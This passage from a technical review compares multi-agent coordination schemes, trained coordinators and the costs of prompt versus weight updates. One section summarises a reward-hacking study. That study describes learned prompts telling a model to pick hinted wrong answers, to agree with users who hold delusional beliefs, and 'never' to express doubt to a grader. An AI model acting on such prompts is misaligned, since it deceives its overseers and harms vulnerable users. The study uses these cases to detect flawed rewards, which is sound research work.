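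Anchan and Sen tested this approach on ledgers, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to keep a running balance. Some transactions reversed a payment from up to 12 steps earlier and identified it only by number. The single agent worked in one long conversation, while each agent in the group handled five transactions and then wrote a short note for the next agent. The single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens in its context to 70.7% with more than 36,000. Anchan and Sen used that curve and a separate measurement of handoff losses to predict that the group would begin to outperform the single agent at ten transactions. The group did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, the only lengths tested. At 100 transactions, both systems generated about 10,000 tokens, but the single agent processed ten times as much input.

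The group's advantage came from clearing the context, which a single agent could also do by summarising its finished work and dropping the details.

How much coordination adds depends heavily on how the work is divided. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) includes a task where several investors' transactions are embedded in long price tables. GPT-5 scored 57.0% with self-consistency and 96.5% with an expert-designed team, in which separate agents extracted and calculated each investor's figures. The team cost only 16% more. Automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points with any model, at five times the cost. The expert's design barely helped GPT-4o, which rose from 22.1% to 22.6%, because the model kept making retrieval and calculation errors within each part.

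Other kinds of task are harder to divide. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations with matched computation. Groups with a central coordinator performed 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, while groups of independent agents performed 70.0% worse on a planning game. Each step in the game constrains the next, so splitting up the work disrupts the reasoning. Groups also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already scored above 45%. That threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from a fitted model that explained about 37% of the variation in performance.

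### Can several models beat the best one?

Voting should be more useful when the models differ, because they may make different mistakes. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 proposed answers and voted until they reached a consensus. The winning agent wrote the final answer after seeing the others' work.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Four models together |
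|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 85.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 87.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.4% (GPT-5) | 88.0% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 69.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 68.3% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the group of models used far more computation. The group's main advantage was that nobody had to know in advance which model would be best on each benchmark.

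The group often had the right answer but failed to choose it. On GPQA-Diamond, at least one agent was right on 95.5% of the questions. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that a bright star would overwhelm a telescope's detector, but the group chose another agent's answer. The votes also depended on what agents could see. When they could see earlier votes, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%. When they could see who had written each answer, GPT-5 voted for its own answer 88.4% of the time, up from 81.0%.

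### Fixed order, free roles

Dochkina compared ways of organising a group in more than 25,000 runs, with groups of 4 to 256 agents. The four main protocols in Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, differ in what an agent knows when it chooses its role:

| Protocol | What each agent knows | Quality, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The finished work of the agents before it | 0.724 |
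| Coordinator | The role that a central agent assigns to it | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | The roles that other agents intend to take | 0.510 |
| Shared | The roles that agents took on earlier tasks | 0.503 |

The sequential protocol scored 44% higher than the shared one. With 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, it also beat the central coordinator by 14%, scoring 0.875 against 0.767. Seeing finished work probably helps an agent avoid repeating it. The choice of roles mattered less in a separate test with eight agents, where free roles raised Claude's quality by 3.5% and lowered the open-weight model GLM-5's by 9.6%.

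Other language models assigned these scores. GPT-4o, and later GPT-5.4, rated each answer from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practicality. The quality score is the total divided by 16, so the lowest possible score is 0.25. All the tasks were synthetic, and no humans checked the ratings. Dochkina acknowledges that language-model judges may prefer long answers, which could favour a protocol where each agent adds to the previous agent's work.

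Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 agents raised the quality score only from 0.964 to 0.967. The larger groups cost 4.6 times as much, and about 45% of their agents chose to do nothing. But these groups used GPT-4.1 mini on the simplest tasks, where the smaller groups' score left almost no room to improve. On the hardest tasks, the same model scored only 0.614 in groups of 32 or 64, and it is unclear whether larger groups would have done better. The published comparisons also have no single-agent baseline, so a developer can use them to decide how to organise a group, but not whether to use one.

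### A manager for coding problems

Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, tested a simple manager on 100 hard programming problems. The manager and workers are the same frozen model, called with a fresh context each time, and they communicate only through files:

1. The manager writes a short plan and a list of tasks.
2. A first worker writes down possible approaches and pitfalls, but no solution.
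3. The manager chooses the next task.
4. A new worker carries it out and rewrites the solution and the notes.
5. A program runs the solution on the problem's public tests, if it can, and reports the first failure to the manager.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat up to ten times. The manager's prompt is fixed and contains no examples of how to coordinate. The table shows average accuracy over five runs and the cost of attempting all 100 problems once.

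| Model | One call | With manager | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | 92.4% | $18.95 → $47.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 81.2% | $0.41 → $1.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8% | 88.0% | $3.41 → $11.71 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 84.2% | 93.0% | $2.73 → $5.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 88.4% | 92.0% | $3.46 → $15.43 |

All five models improved, and their costs rose by a factor of 2 to 4.5. For about a tenth of the price, Qwen3.8 Flash Next with a manager matched a single call to Claude Fable 5, which scored 90.4% for $61.11.

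Other models gained less consistently in an earlier version, which allowed only four rounds and ran no tests. When Kimi-K3 could reason before answering, it scored 86% with or without the manager. With reasoning turned off and a smaller output limit, the manager raised its score from 33.4% to 65.0%. The written plan seems to partly make up for a model's inability to plan internally. With the manager, Qwen3.6-35B without reasoning fell from 35% to 27% in a single run, though its score barely changed over five runs with the smaller output limit. On one problem, its manager rejected a sound approach as too error-prone and chose a slower one.

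Gao and colleagues did not compare the manager with a single agent that had the same number of tokens. The manager also received test results for 73 of the 100 problems, while the single call received none. A fairer baseline would make about three independent attempts and use the public tests to choose among them. The tests cannot explain all the gains, because the earlier version raised Claude Opus 5 from 88% to 95% without them, although that was only one run. The output limit explains part of Qwen3.8-27B's large gain. Of its 500 single calls, 35 produced no code, mostly because the model ran out of tokens while reasoning. The manager solved the problem in 28 of those cases, which accounts for 5.6 of the 25.6 points.

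### Work that no agent can do alone

In all these tests, one agent could in principle do the whole job. Communication can help more when each agent holds different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of the Llama model different parts of the evidence and had them debate which of four options was right. They chose correctly only 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, while one copy with all the evidence scored 92.5%. Every agent shared all of its private evidence in only 6% of cases. When the agents' messages were replaced with messages about other problems, they scored 24.8%.

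*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, trade, build and fight. Some actions work only if two or three agents perform them at the same moment, or if one agent starts them and another finishes them within a few turns. Scores are percentages of the maximum reward.

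| Team | Total, easy | Total, hard | Coordination tasks, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 language models | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.1 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 | 15.4 | 17.5 |
| Trained agents, 100 million steps | 15.1 | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| Trained agents, 1 billion steps | 21.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| Three people, one session | 26.6 | 22.1 | 18.9 |

The trained agents are networks that learned this one game by reinforcement learning, not language models, so the comparison doesn't show what training would do for a language model. On the hard setting, Gemini matched these agents, which had trained for a billion steps, without practicing the game. But the average language-model team was far behind the trained agents, and GPT-5.4 did much better on ordinary tasks than on coordination. Newer models have since replaced both Gemini and GPT-5.4, so these scores reflect the models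 of early 2026.

Messages mattered more than anything else that Tessera and colleagues removed. Without them, Gemini's coordination score on the hard setting fell from 17.5 to 5.3, while its score on ordinary tasks fell only from 13.8 to 11.6. Six teams that mixed models averaged 3.3 points lower on coordination than the same models did in single-model teams.

### Spending more compute or learning from experience

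Most of these groups spend more compute on each task but cannot learn from experience, because they keep nothing when the task ends. The manager's files in GVS5H last for one problem, and ALEM's teams carry no notes from one game to the next. On the product database, such a group would have to discover on the first question that electronics prices are in cents, and discover it again on the fortieth. Dochkina's shared protocol did give agents a history of roles from earlier tasks, and it scored lowest. But those agents also had to choose their roles without seeing each other's work, so the result is weak evidence about the value of the history.

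Asawa and colleagues measured how much single agents gain from what they keep from earlier tasks. The same measurement on a group would separate learning from the benefits of coordination. If a group scores 80% both with and without what it kept, it has learned nothing from those tasks, though coordination may still be worthwhile.

When a group of agents does learn from experience, it may learn no more than a single agent would. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, used experience on simulated household tasks to rewrite the prompts of a frozen 7-billion-parameter model. A single agent improved from 65.7% to 75.4%. A team with a planner, an executor and a critic reached 76.9%, not significantly more than the single agent, and made 1.8 times as many model calls per task. The rewriting left the planner's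 and critic's prompts empty, so everything the team learned was in the executor's prompt. A larger model might make better use of the other roles. A group could also keep shared notes or, as in Trinity and Conductor, learn through a trained coordinator while the models it directs stay frozen.

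## Can a small trained coordinator replace training the main model?

A small trained coordinator can probably replace training the main model in some cases, but no published experiment seems to compare the two with equal data and compute. The coordinator learns from rewards which model should act next and in what role, or which operation the harness should run, while the models that do the work stay frozen. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls this the cheapest and most common way to train an orchestrator. This approach also works with closed models, whose weights a developer cannot change.

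### Trinity: a model and a role for each turn

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TRINITY*, describe a coordinator with fewer than 20,000 trained parameters. It chooses among GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four open-weight options, two of which are the same Qwen model with and without reasoning. Each turn has four steps:

1. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the question and everything written so far.
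2. The program takes the model's hidden state, the 1,024 numbers it has computed internally at one point in the text. It discards any text the model generates.
3. A single matrix with 10,240 entries turns the hidden state into ten scores, seven for the models and three for the roles.
4. The chosen model acts as a Thinker, which plans or criticises, a Worker, which carries out part of the task, or a Verifier, which accepts the answer or asks for a revision.

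The process ends when a Verifier accepts the answer, or after five turns. Training adjusts the matrix and another 9,216 numbers inside Qwen3-0.6B. It uses an evolutionary method, which needs no gradient. In each round, the program creates about 32 variants of the current parameters m:

θᵢ = m + σ·D·zᵢ

Here zᵢ is a random vector, σ sets the overall size of the changes, and D scales the change to each parameter separately. The program runs each variant 16 times and counts the correct answers. It then sets the new m to a weighted average of the best variants and adjusts σ and D.

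Xu and colleagues trained the coordinator with evolution because each parameter has only a tiny effect on a right-or-wrong reward, which makes gradient estimates very noisy. With similar budgets, the coordinator averaged 70% across four benchmarks when trained with evolution, 66% with supervised training, 60% with random search and 37% with REINFORCE. This comparison covers only ways of training the coordinator, so it isn't evidence that coordination works better than training the models themselves with reinforcement learning. On one benchmark, REINFORCE scored below a random choice of models, so poor tuning may explain part of its result.

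### Conductor: instructions and what each model sees

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, train a larger coordinator that can write instructions. Their Conductor is a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. It reads a question and writes a plan of up to five steps, each with a model, an instruction and a list of the earlier answers that the model may see. A plan for the product database might look like this:

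| Step | Model | Instruction | Earlier answers it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work out the meaning and unit of each column | None |
| 2 | GPT-5 | Write the query | Step 1 |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Check the units and correct the query | Steps 1 and 2 |

A plan gets a reward of 0 if the program cannot read it, 0.5 if it is readable but leads to a wrong answer, and 1 if it leads to a right answer. GRPO compares 64 plans for the same question and updates only the Conductor's weights.

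Training a coordinator does not necessarily take less experience than ordinary reinforcement learning. The Conductor had a training set of 960 problems and wrote 51,200 plans over 200 updates, with four questions per update. That is more than twice the number of attempts in each GRPO run that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA. Training ran on two Nvidia H100 chips, but each plan also required calls to much larger models. The trained Conductor averaged three calls per plan, and at that rate training would have taken about 150,000 calls.

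The Conductor's instructions seem to matter as well as its choice of models. A 3-billion-parameter Conductor learned to choose the same models about as often as the 7-billion-parameter version, but scored lower on programming problems. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better instructions.

### How much comes from picking the right model?

Both systems come from the company Sakana AI, and the two papers use the same pool of models. In the main comparisons, each model could write at most 4,096 tokens per call, with little or no internal reasoning. The single models in this table had five times that output limit, to allow for the coordinators' multiple turns:

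| System | MATH500 (mathematics) | MMLU (general knowledge) | RLPR (general reasoning) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductor | 89.3% | 93.1% | 42.6% | 64.3% | 72.4% |
| Trinity | 88.0% | 91.6% | 40.7% | 61.5% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 91.5% | 39.6% | 52.9% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 89.4% | 32.7% | 58.4% | 64.0% |
| Mixture of Agents (untrained group) | 83.1% | 88.5% | 38.4% | 38.6% | 62.1% |

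A developer could get part of this gain without training anything, by sending programming questions to GPT-5 and everything else to Gemini. From the table, that rule would average 69.0%, which is 3.4 points below the Conductor and 1.4 below Trinity. In Trinity's ablations where one model filled all three roles, choosing the best model for each benchmark would have given a similar score, 69.1%. Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states also separated the four benchmarks perfectly, so recognising the type of question may account for much of Trinity's success.

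The choice of benchmarks favoured coordination too. Xu and colleagues searched for the combination of benchmarks and models that maximised:

relative error reduction = (Z − S) / (1 − S)

Z is the average score when each benchmark goes to the model that does best on it, and S is the average score of the best single model. If one model were best on every benchmark, Z would equal S and the ratio would be zero. The search therefore selected a setting where choosing between models was useful. This is reasonable for developing a coordinator, but it overstates the gain on an arbitrary set of tasks.

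The output limit exaggerated some gains as well. On the 2025 AIME mathematics problems, the Conductor scored 66.7% with the limit, and the best single model scored 46.7%. Without it, the Conductor scored 93.3% and GPT-5 alone scored 90.8%. Across seven benchmarks without the limit, the Conductor averaged 77.3% and GPT-5 averaged 74.8%. Using the best model for each benchmark would have given an average of 75.8%.

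Voting is a harder baseline to beat. On MMLU, a vote over five answers from Gemini scored 91.6%, the same as Trinity. The Conductor scored 93.1% and used fewer than half as many tokens as the vote. This is reasonable evidence, though only for multiple-choice questions, that a trained coordinator can use extra calls better than repeated sampling does.

Training the coordinator mattered. When Xu and colleagues instead prompted Gemini to choose the model and role at each turn, the four scores averaged 53.8%, well below what Gemini achieved alone. Gemini seemed unable to keep track of what all seven models were good at. However, nearly all these tests use self-contained questions, and Trinity cannot yet use tools.

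A coordinator can also learn when a cheaper model is good enough. During the training of *E³-Orch* (2026), the share of calls to the cheaper of two models rose from 59% to 75% on mathematics and fell from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks. *Multi-Agent Coordination Adaptation via Structure-Guided Orchestration* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty for token use from the reward and restricts which agents can work together. The paper reports that its system used 43% fewer tokens than other adaptive groups of agents and was more accurate.

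### HarnessMDP: learning the next operation from a log

Even with only one model, a coordinator can choose what to do next. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) trains a controller to choose among seven harness operations: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise and submit. The controller's input is the progress so far, including tool results, failures and the remaining budget. The language model carries out each operation with its weights frozen.

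The controller learns by advantage-weighted regression from a fixed log, which holds several attempts at each task, made with the original harness and exploratory versions of it. An attempt's advantage, A, is its final score minus the average score for the same task. For example, if three attempts at a database question score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the advantages are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. With β = 0.2, the weights exp(A/β) are 4.5, 0.6 and 0.4. If only the first attempt includes a check, the controller mostly imitates the attempt with the check. Every operation in that attempt gets the same weight, and without a critic HarnessMDP cannot combine good parts of different attempts.

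| Setting | Original harness | Trained controller | Gain | Gain from plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Retail, adapted (customer service) | 33.7% | 51.9% | 18.2 points | 8.2 points |
| DB-Bench, adapted (database questions) | 41.5% | 54.7% | 13.2 points | 5.8 points |
| Coding | 71.2% | 81.2% | 10.0 points | −8.3 points |

These are the three largest gains among eight settings. Two of the others improved by 1.4 and 2.6 points, and three got slightly worse. On the first two tasks in the table, plain imitation of the log produced nearly half the gain, presumably because the log included better harnesses than the original.

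The evidence is thin. The two adapted benchmarks had 16 training tasks and 20 test tasks each, and coding had 80 and 20. Yi and Song ran nine attempts at each test task, but 180 attempts at 20 tasks are much weaker evidence about new tasks than attempts at 180 different ones would be. The scores come from the researchers' own rubrics, so they are not comparable with published results on τ-bench or DB-Bench. The same scoring procedure supplied the training rewards. If it overrated certain answers, the controller could learn to produce them, and this would appear as improvement on the test. The coding rubric, which Yi and Song revised because scores were already close to the maximum, even gives some credit for testing and checking.

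Checking cannot explain the whole gain, however. On τ-bench, only 17.2% of the trained controller's attempts included a check before submission. Even if the check had turned certain failure into certain success in each of those attempts, the average score would have risen by 17.2 points, less than the 18.2 observed. Forcing a check on every attempt added just 0.1 points on τ-bench and nothing on coding. The rest of the gain must come from other changes in which operations the controller chose and when.

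### Two other uses of offline learning

Retrospex (2024), an earlier system, kept its language model frozen and used a critic trained by offline reinforcement learning. The critic guides the agent's actions in its environment, much as JitRL's stored returns do, whereas HarnessMDP chooses harness operations.

*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay, 2026) applies Conservative Q-Learning to document retrieval. The program has to collect enough passages from insurance policies to decide whether a medical procedure qualifies for coverage. At each step, it picks one of ten passages or stops. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and -1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each passage collected.

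A pretrained encoder, Sentence-BERT, turns the text into numbers, a network with about 265,000 parameters chooses the passages, and fixed rules make the coverage decision. No model generates text, so the system is not a language-model agent.

| Method | Correct decisions | Steps | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-Learning | 92.0% | 20.0 | −1.06 |
| Plain imitation | 92.0% | 20.0 | −1.06 |
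| DPO, applied to single steps | 92.0% | 10.6 | −0.12 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 62.5% | 3.4 | 0.01 |
| Always five passages | 62.0% | 6.0 | −0.26 |

Conservative Q-Learning was 30 points more accurate than the best fixed rule, but only because it always retrieved passages until it reached the limit of 20 steps. It tied with imitation for last place on the reward it was supposed to maximise. Sharifullin and colleagues explain that the conservative penalty treated stopping as poorly supported because it occurs only once in each logged attempt. When they doubled the reward penalty for each passage, the average fell to 14.9 steps and accuracy barely changed. A coordinator trained from logs could have the same problem, since "submit" also occurs at most once per attempt.

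### When the models change

A coordinator learns what particular models are good at, and that knowledge goes out of date when a developer replaces one of them. The Conductor's first version rarely used the open-weight models. After Nielsen and colleagues trained it further with a random subset of models for each question, it could combine the open-weight models well enough to beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%.

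Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, avoid this retraining by separating the plan from the choice of models. One component splits the task and decides whether each part needs a single model, a debate or a review. Another matches models to the parts. Each new model first attempts a fixed set of test problems. Its predicted success on a subtask is its success rate on those problems, weighted by their similarity to the subtask. For example, if the three most similar problems have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the model solves the first and third, its score is 0.7. Wu and Lu report that the system still works with entirely new models.

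Replacing a model may require some recalibration even when the coordinator can stay the same. Ghosh and Chakraborty (2026), in *Route, Communicate, and Reason*, replaced one model in a trained group with another of similar size. With recalibration on 64 sample questions, accuracy on a set of exam questions fell from 78.2% to 71.8%, then recovered to 77.9% within ten batches. Without recalibration, accuracy fell to about 60% after a swap and was still at 71.4% after ten batches.

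### Training the coordinator or the workers

Ghosh and Chakraborty's system, GRADE, trains small networks to select which frozen models to consult, which of them can read each other's work, and which answers to drop. In their main results, they compare GRADE with Puppeteer, another trained coordinator, and with MAPoRL, which uses reinforcement learning to train the models themselves to collaborate.

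| System | What training changes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | Coordination and the combination of answers | 63.9% |
| Puppeteer | Coordination | 62.1% |
| MAPoRL | The models doing the work | 59.3% |
| Vote among four models | Nothing | 53.9% |

Both coordinators did better than MAPoRL, but the systems use different numbers and kinds of models. GRADE also trains an encoder, adapters and a component that produces the final answer, so it changes more than the choice of which model acts. The results show that a trained coordinator can compete with trained workers, but not whether training the coordinator or the workers would improve the same group more with the same experience.

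Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Delegation to Coordination* that the workers should not stay frozen, because a main agent and its subagents cannot adapt to each other if only the main agent learns. Their system for web research trains both. A judge rates each subagent's report, so that a useful report is not penalised for a wrong final answer. Suppose one subagent correctly reports that prices are in cents, another misleads the main agent, and the attempt has an advantage of −0.6. Shared credit would penalise both reports, whereas this system penalises only the misleading one.

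On BrowseComp, this rule raised accuracy by 2.5 points over training both with shared credit. Both methods train the subagents, so the comparison does not measure how much that training adds.

A direct test would compare two copies of the same group of models on the same tasks. One copy would get a trained coordinator. In the other, reinforcement learning would update the workers' weights while the harness stayed fixed. Both would get the same number of attempts and the same total compute, including the workers' calls.

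### When a coordinator could be enough

Training a coordinator can plausibly replace training the workers when the workers already have the necessary skills and most errors come from choosing the wrong model, doing things in the wrong order or failing to check. A developer can test how much the choice of model matters before training anything. Suppose three models each answer the same 100 database questions. The best one gets 70 right, and at least one model is right on 90. Choosing the best model for each question would then add 20 points. If at least one model is right on only 72, it would add just two. On three of its four benchmarks, Trinity came close to the score that perfect choices would give.

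Splitting up the work can take a group past the limit, as when GPT-5 handled the investors' transactions much better in an expert-designed team. But each part still needs a worker that can do it. If the workers fail under every plan, all the readable plans earn the same reward, and GRPO provides no signal about which of them is better. A coordinator would probably have had this problem with Kim and colleagues' mathematics model, which needed training before harness changes could help much.

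Errors in ordering steps and checking work are harder to measure, but a developer can first try a fixed rule, such as requiring a test query before every answer. If the rule helps on some questions but wastes steps on others, a controller like HarnessMDP's could learn when to apply it.

The type of coordinator also limits what it can learn. Trinity can learn that GPT-5 writes better SQL, but its ten scores cannot convey to GPT-5 that electronics prices are in cents. HarnessMDP could learn to run a check that reveals the unit. The Conductor could learn the unit itself and include it in its instructions, although a note in the context would provide the same fact without training.

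## What does each kind of update cost, and can it be inspected and undone?

A developer pays for training up front, whereas text in the context adds a small cost to every model call. Training is therefore cheaper only if the agent does enough tasks before the training goes out of date. Weight and text updates also differ in which models they work with and in how easily a developer can find and remove a bad lesson.

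### When training pays for itself

Suppose a trained model can do without text that the frozen model needs. The number of tasks at which training breaks even is:

N = C_train / (k · T · p)

Here C_train is the cost of training, k is the number of model calls per task, T is the number of extra tokens in each call, and p is the price per token. For example, an agent might make 20 calls per task, each with 40,000 tokens of past attempts in the context. Providers charge less for cached tokens, which the model has processed recently and does not need to process again. At an assumed $0.30 per million cached tokens, the extra context costs $0.24 per task, so a $600 training run breaks even after 2,500 tasks.

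The assumed price is realistic. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists cached tokens at $0.20 per million for GPT-5.6 Terra and $1.00 for GPT-6 Astra, which would move the break-even point to 3,750 and 750 tasks, respectively. The assumed training cost is plausible too. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists rates for Tinker, the company's training service. At those rates, generating and training on 24,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $545 for the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, excluding prompts and tool results. But context is also cheap for a small model, and at Tinker's cached rate of $0.06 per million tokens for Qwen3.5-9B, the break-even point rises to 12,500 tasks.

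The formula leaves out the extra cost of serving a custom model and the cost of finding good text in the first place. Including both gives:

N = (C_train − C_search) / (c_context − c_serving)

C_search is the cost of a prompt search, and the two terms below the line are the extra costs per task of context and of serving. The table changes one assumption at a time, using invented figures:

| Situation | Calculation | Break-even |
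|---|---|---|
| Original example | $600 / $0.24 | 2,500 tasks |
| Serving the custom model adds $0.10 per task | $600 / $0.14 | 4,286 tasks |
| The model needs training three times | $1,800 / $0.24 | 7,500 tasks |
| A $100 prompt search replaces the past attempts with 1,000 tokens of instructions | $500 / $0.006 | 83,333 tasks |

A short prompt makes the biggest difference, because it removes most of the cost that training would save. Training also never breaks even if serving the trained model adds $0.24 or more per task. AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning* describes both on-demand use and reserved capacity for a trained model. If reserved capacity cost $1,200 a month, the agent would need to run 5,000 tasks a month just to cover that.

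Repeated training is hard to avoid because facts change and providers retire models. Thinking Machines retired 19 models from Tinker on one day in June 2026. When a model is retired, a developer has to train a new adapter for its replacement but can at least try the old prompt on it.

These figures assume both agents succeed equally often. In experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues, the best context policy beat GRPO by 12.4 percentage points. If each failure costs $5, that gap is worth $0.62 per task, more than the cost of the context in the example. A developer should therefore compare success rates before working out token prices.

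### Which models a developer can train

Context updates work with any model that accepts text, including closed models. Weight updates require either open weights or a provider that offers training, and training access to closed models varies.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Organisations that had never used it have been unable to start training since May 2026, and active customers will be unable to create new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base models, which it will do for GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

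Google still offers this kind of training. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a service that can also start from the result of an earlier training job, so a developer can add new experience in stages. Access to training for Anthropic's models is much narrower. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova models as trainable, but the only Anthropic model on the list is Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from 2024.

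A new customer who wants to update a model's weights can choose Gemini, Nova, an old Claude model or an open-weight model. The open-weight options now include large models such as Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Training it on Tinker costs $32 per million tokens, about 80 times the rate for gpt-oss-20b.

### When the prompt describes the exploit

A developer can read a prompt before deploying it, but cannot learn much by reading the numbers in an adapter. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested how useful this is when the reward is flawed. An agent may then learn to raise its score without doing what the designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Biddulph and Carroll applied GEPA and reinforcement learning separately to the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in three environments:

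- In Hinted MMLU, the model answers multiple-choice questions. Half of them contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, and on those questions only the hinted answer earns a reward.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, a user asks whether a delusional idea is true. If notes on past conversations show that the user trusts AI uncritically, the model earns a reward for agreeing. With sceptical users, it earns one for a sensible answer.
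- In Word Chain, the model links two words through common phrases and then has to criticise its own answer. Another language model grades the whole response, so honest criticism can lower the score.

Biddulph and Carroll also calculated a "true reward" for the behaviour they actually wanted. The table shows the GEPA prompts that earned the most from the flawed reward, with one prompt for each of the six types of hint in Hinted MMLU:

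| Environment | Flawed reward | True reward | Share of opportunities exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

In two of the three environments, no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning's reward. But reinforcement learning needed about 20 to 160 times as many model calls. GEPA had a budget of 1,000 scored attempts per run, while the training settings allowed up to 20,480 attempts in Hinted MMLU and 160,000 in Targeted Sycophancy. All 24 training runs, together with Qwen's attempts for GEPA, cost about $4,000. The other models cost more than another $1,000.

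GEPA's prompts often contained an explicit statement of the exploit. One instructed the model to choose any option marked with a black square, regardless of the facts. The best prompt for Targeted Sycophancy divided users into believers and sceptics and included a separate script for each. The best one for Word Chain ended with "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer."

The models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned their exploits less consistently in the reasoning they wrote before answering. This comparison favours prompts somewhat, because Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning. In most GEPA runs, they also included an instruction to look for exploits, because the models writing the prompts seemed reluctant to suggest them. In Word Chain, only one run without that instruction produced frequent exploitation.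 Its prompts described the exploit in 32% of cases where the model used it, compared with 93% for prompts from runs with the instruction and 1% for the trained models' reasoning.

These results suggest that a developer can check a reward with little compute before training on it, by running a prompt search on the same reward and reading the resulting prompts. If a prompt tells the model to hide its doubts from the grader, the developer can remove the model's commentary before grading and then train on the corrected reward.

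### What a readable prompt leaves out

A model may already have a fault that its prompt doesn't mention. In an early version of Word Chain, with a weaker request for self-criticism, the model rarely criticised itself whatever its prompt, so GEPA didn't need to write an instruction against self-criticism.

Text can also encourage an exploit without describing it. One prompt called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the model then copied the answer in the script more often. Another prompt required three-word chains and prohibited weak links. When the model could not satisfy both instructions, it usually used a weak link and did not mention the problem.

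Conversely, a prompt can describe behaviour that rarely happens. Of the 56 Hinted MMLU prompts that led to little exploitation, 30 contained an instruction to exploit the hint. Many of these came from tests where the user had told the model not to rely on its previous answer, and the model often followed the user instead of the prompt. Long prompts may also contain instructions that have no effect. Biddulph and Carroll could often cut a prompt to less than half its length while keeping at least 95% of its reward.

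Removing an exploit from a prompt also requires knowledge of the task. When a language model edited GEPA's prompts for Word Chain, the rate of exploitation fell from 47.0% to 24.7% if the model had a description of the exploit, but only to 43.4% if it had just a general definition of reward hacking. The editor left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it had not been told that every user had asked for criticism. A developer should therefore read a learned prompt alongside real requests, then test the agent's behaviour.

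### Undoing one lesson

A developer can undo most updates quickly by keeping old versions, but the methods remove different amounts of learning:

| Update | How to undo it | What else the developer loses | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory entry | Delete the entry | Nothing, if the entry held one lesson | Attempts and later notes that it influenced |
| Prompt | Restore an earlier version | Useful changes made since then | Attempts and notes made with the newer prompt |
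| LoRA adapter | Remove it or load an earlier version | Everything the removed training taught | Attempts and notes made with the adapter |

Suppose the database agent has a note with the wrong unit for electronics prices. Deleting that note leaves the agent's notes on the other columns intact. A developer can also test a suspect note by running the same questions with and without it, as Huang and Ma did for single claims.

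If the agent learned the wrong unit through training, removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, provided that the developer kept the original weights. But it also removes whatever the adapter taught about the other columns. A bad lesson has no separate place in the adapter that a developer could delete. After n updates, the weights are:

θₙ = θ₀ + η·g₁(θ₀) + η·g₂(θ₁) + … + η·gₙ(θₙ₋₁)

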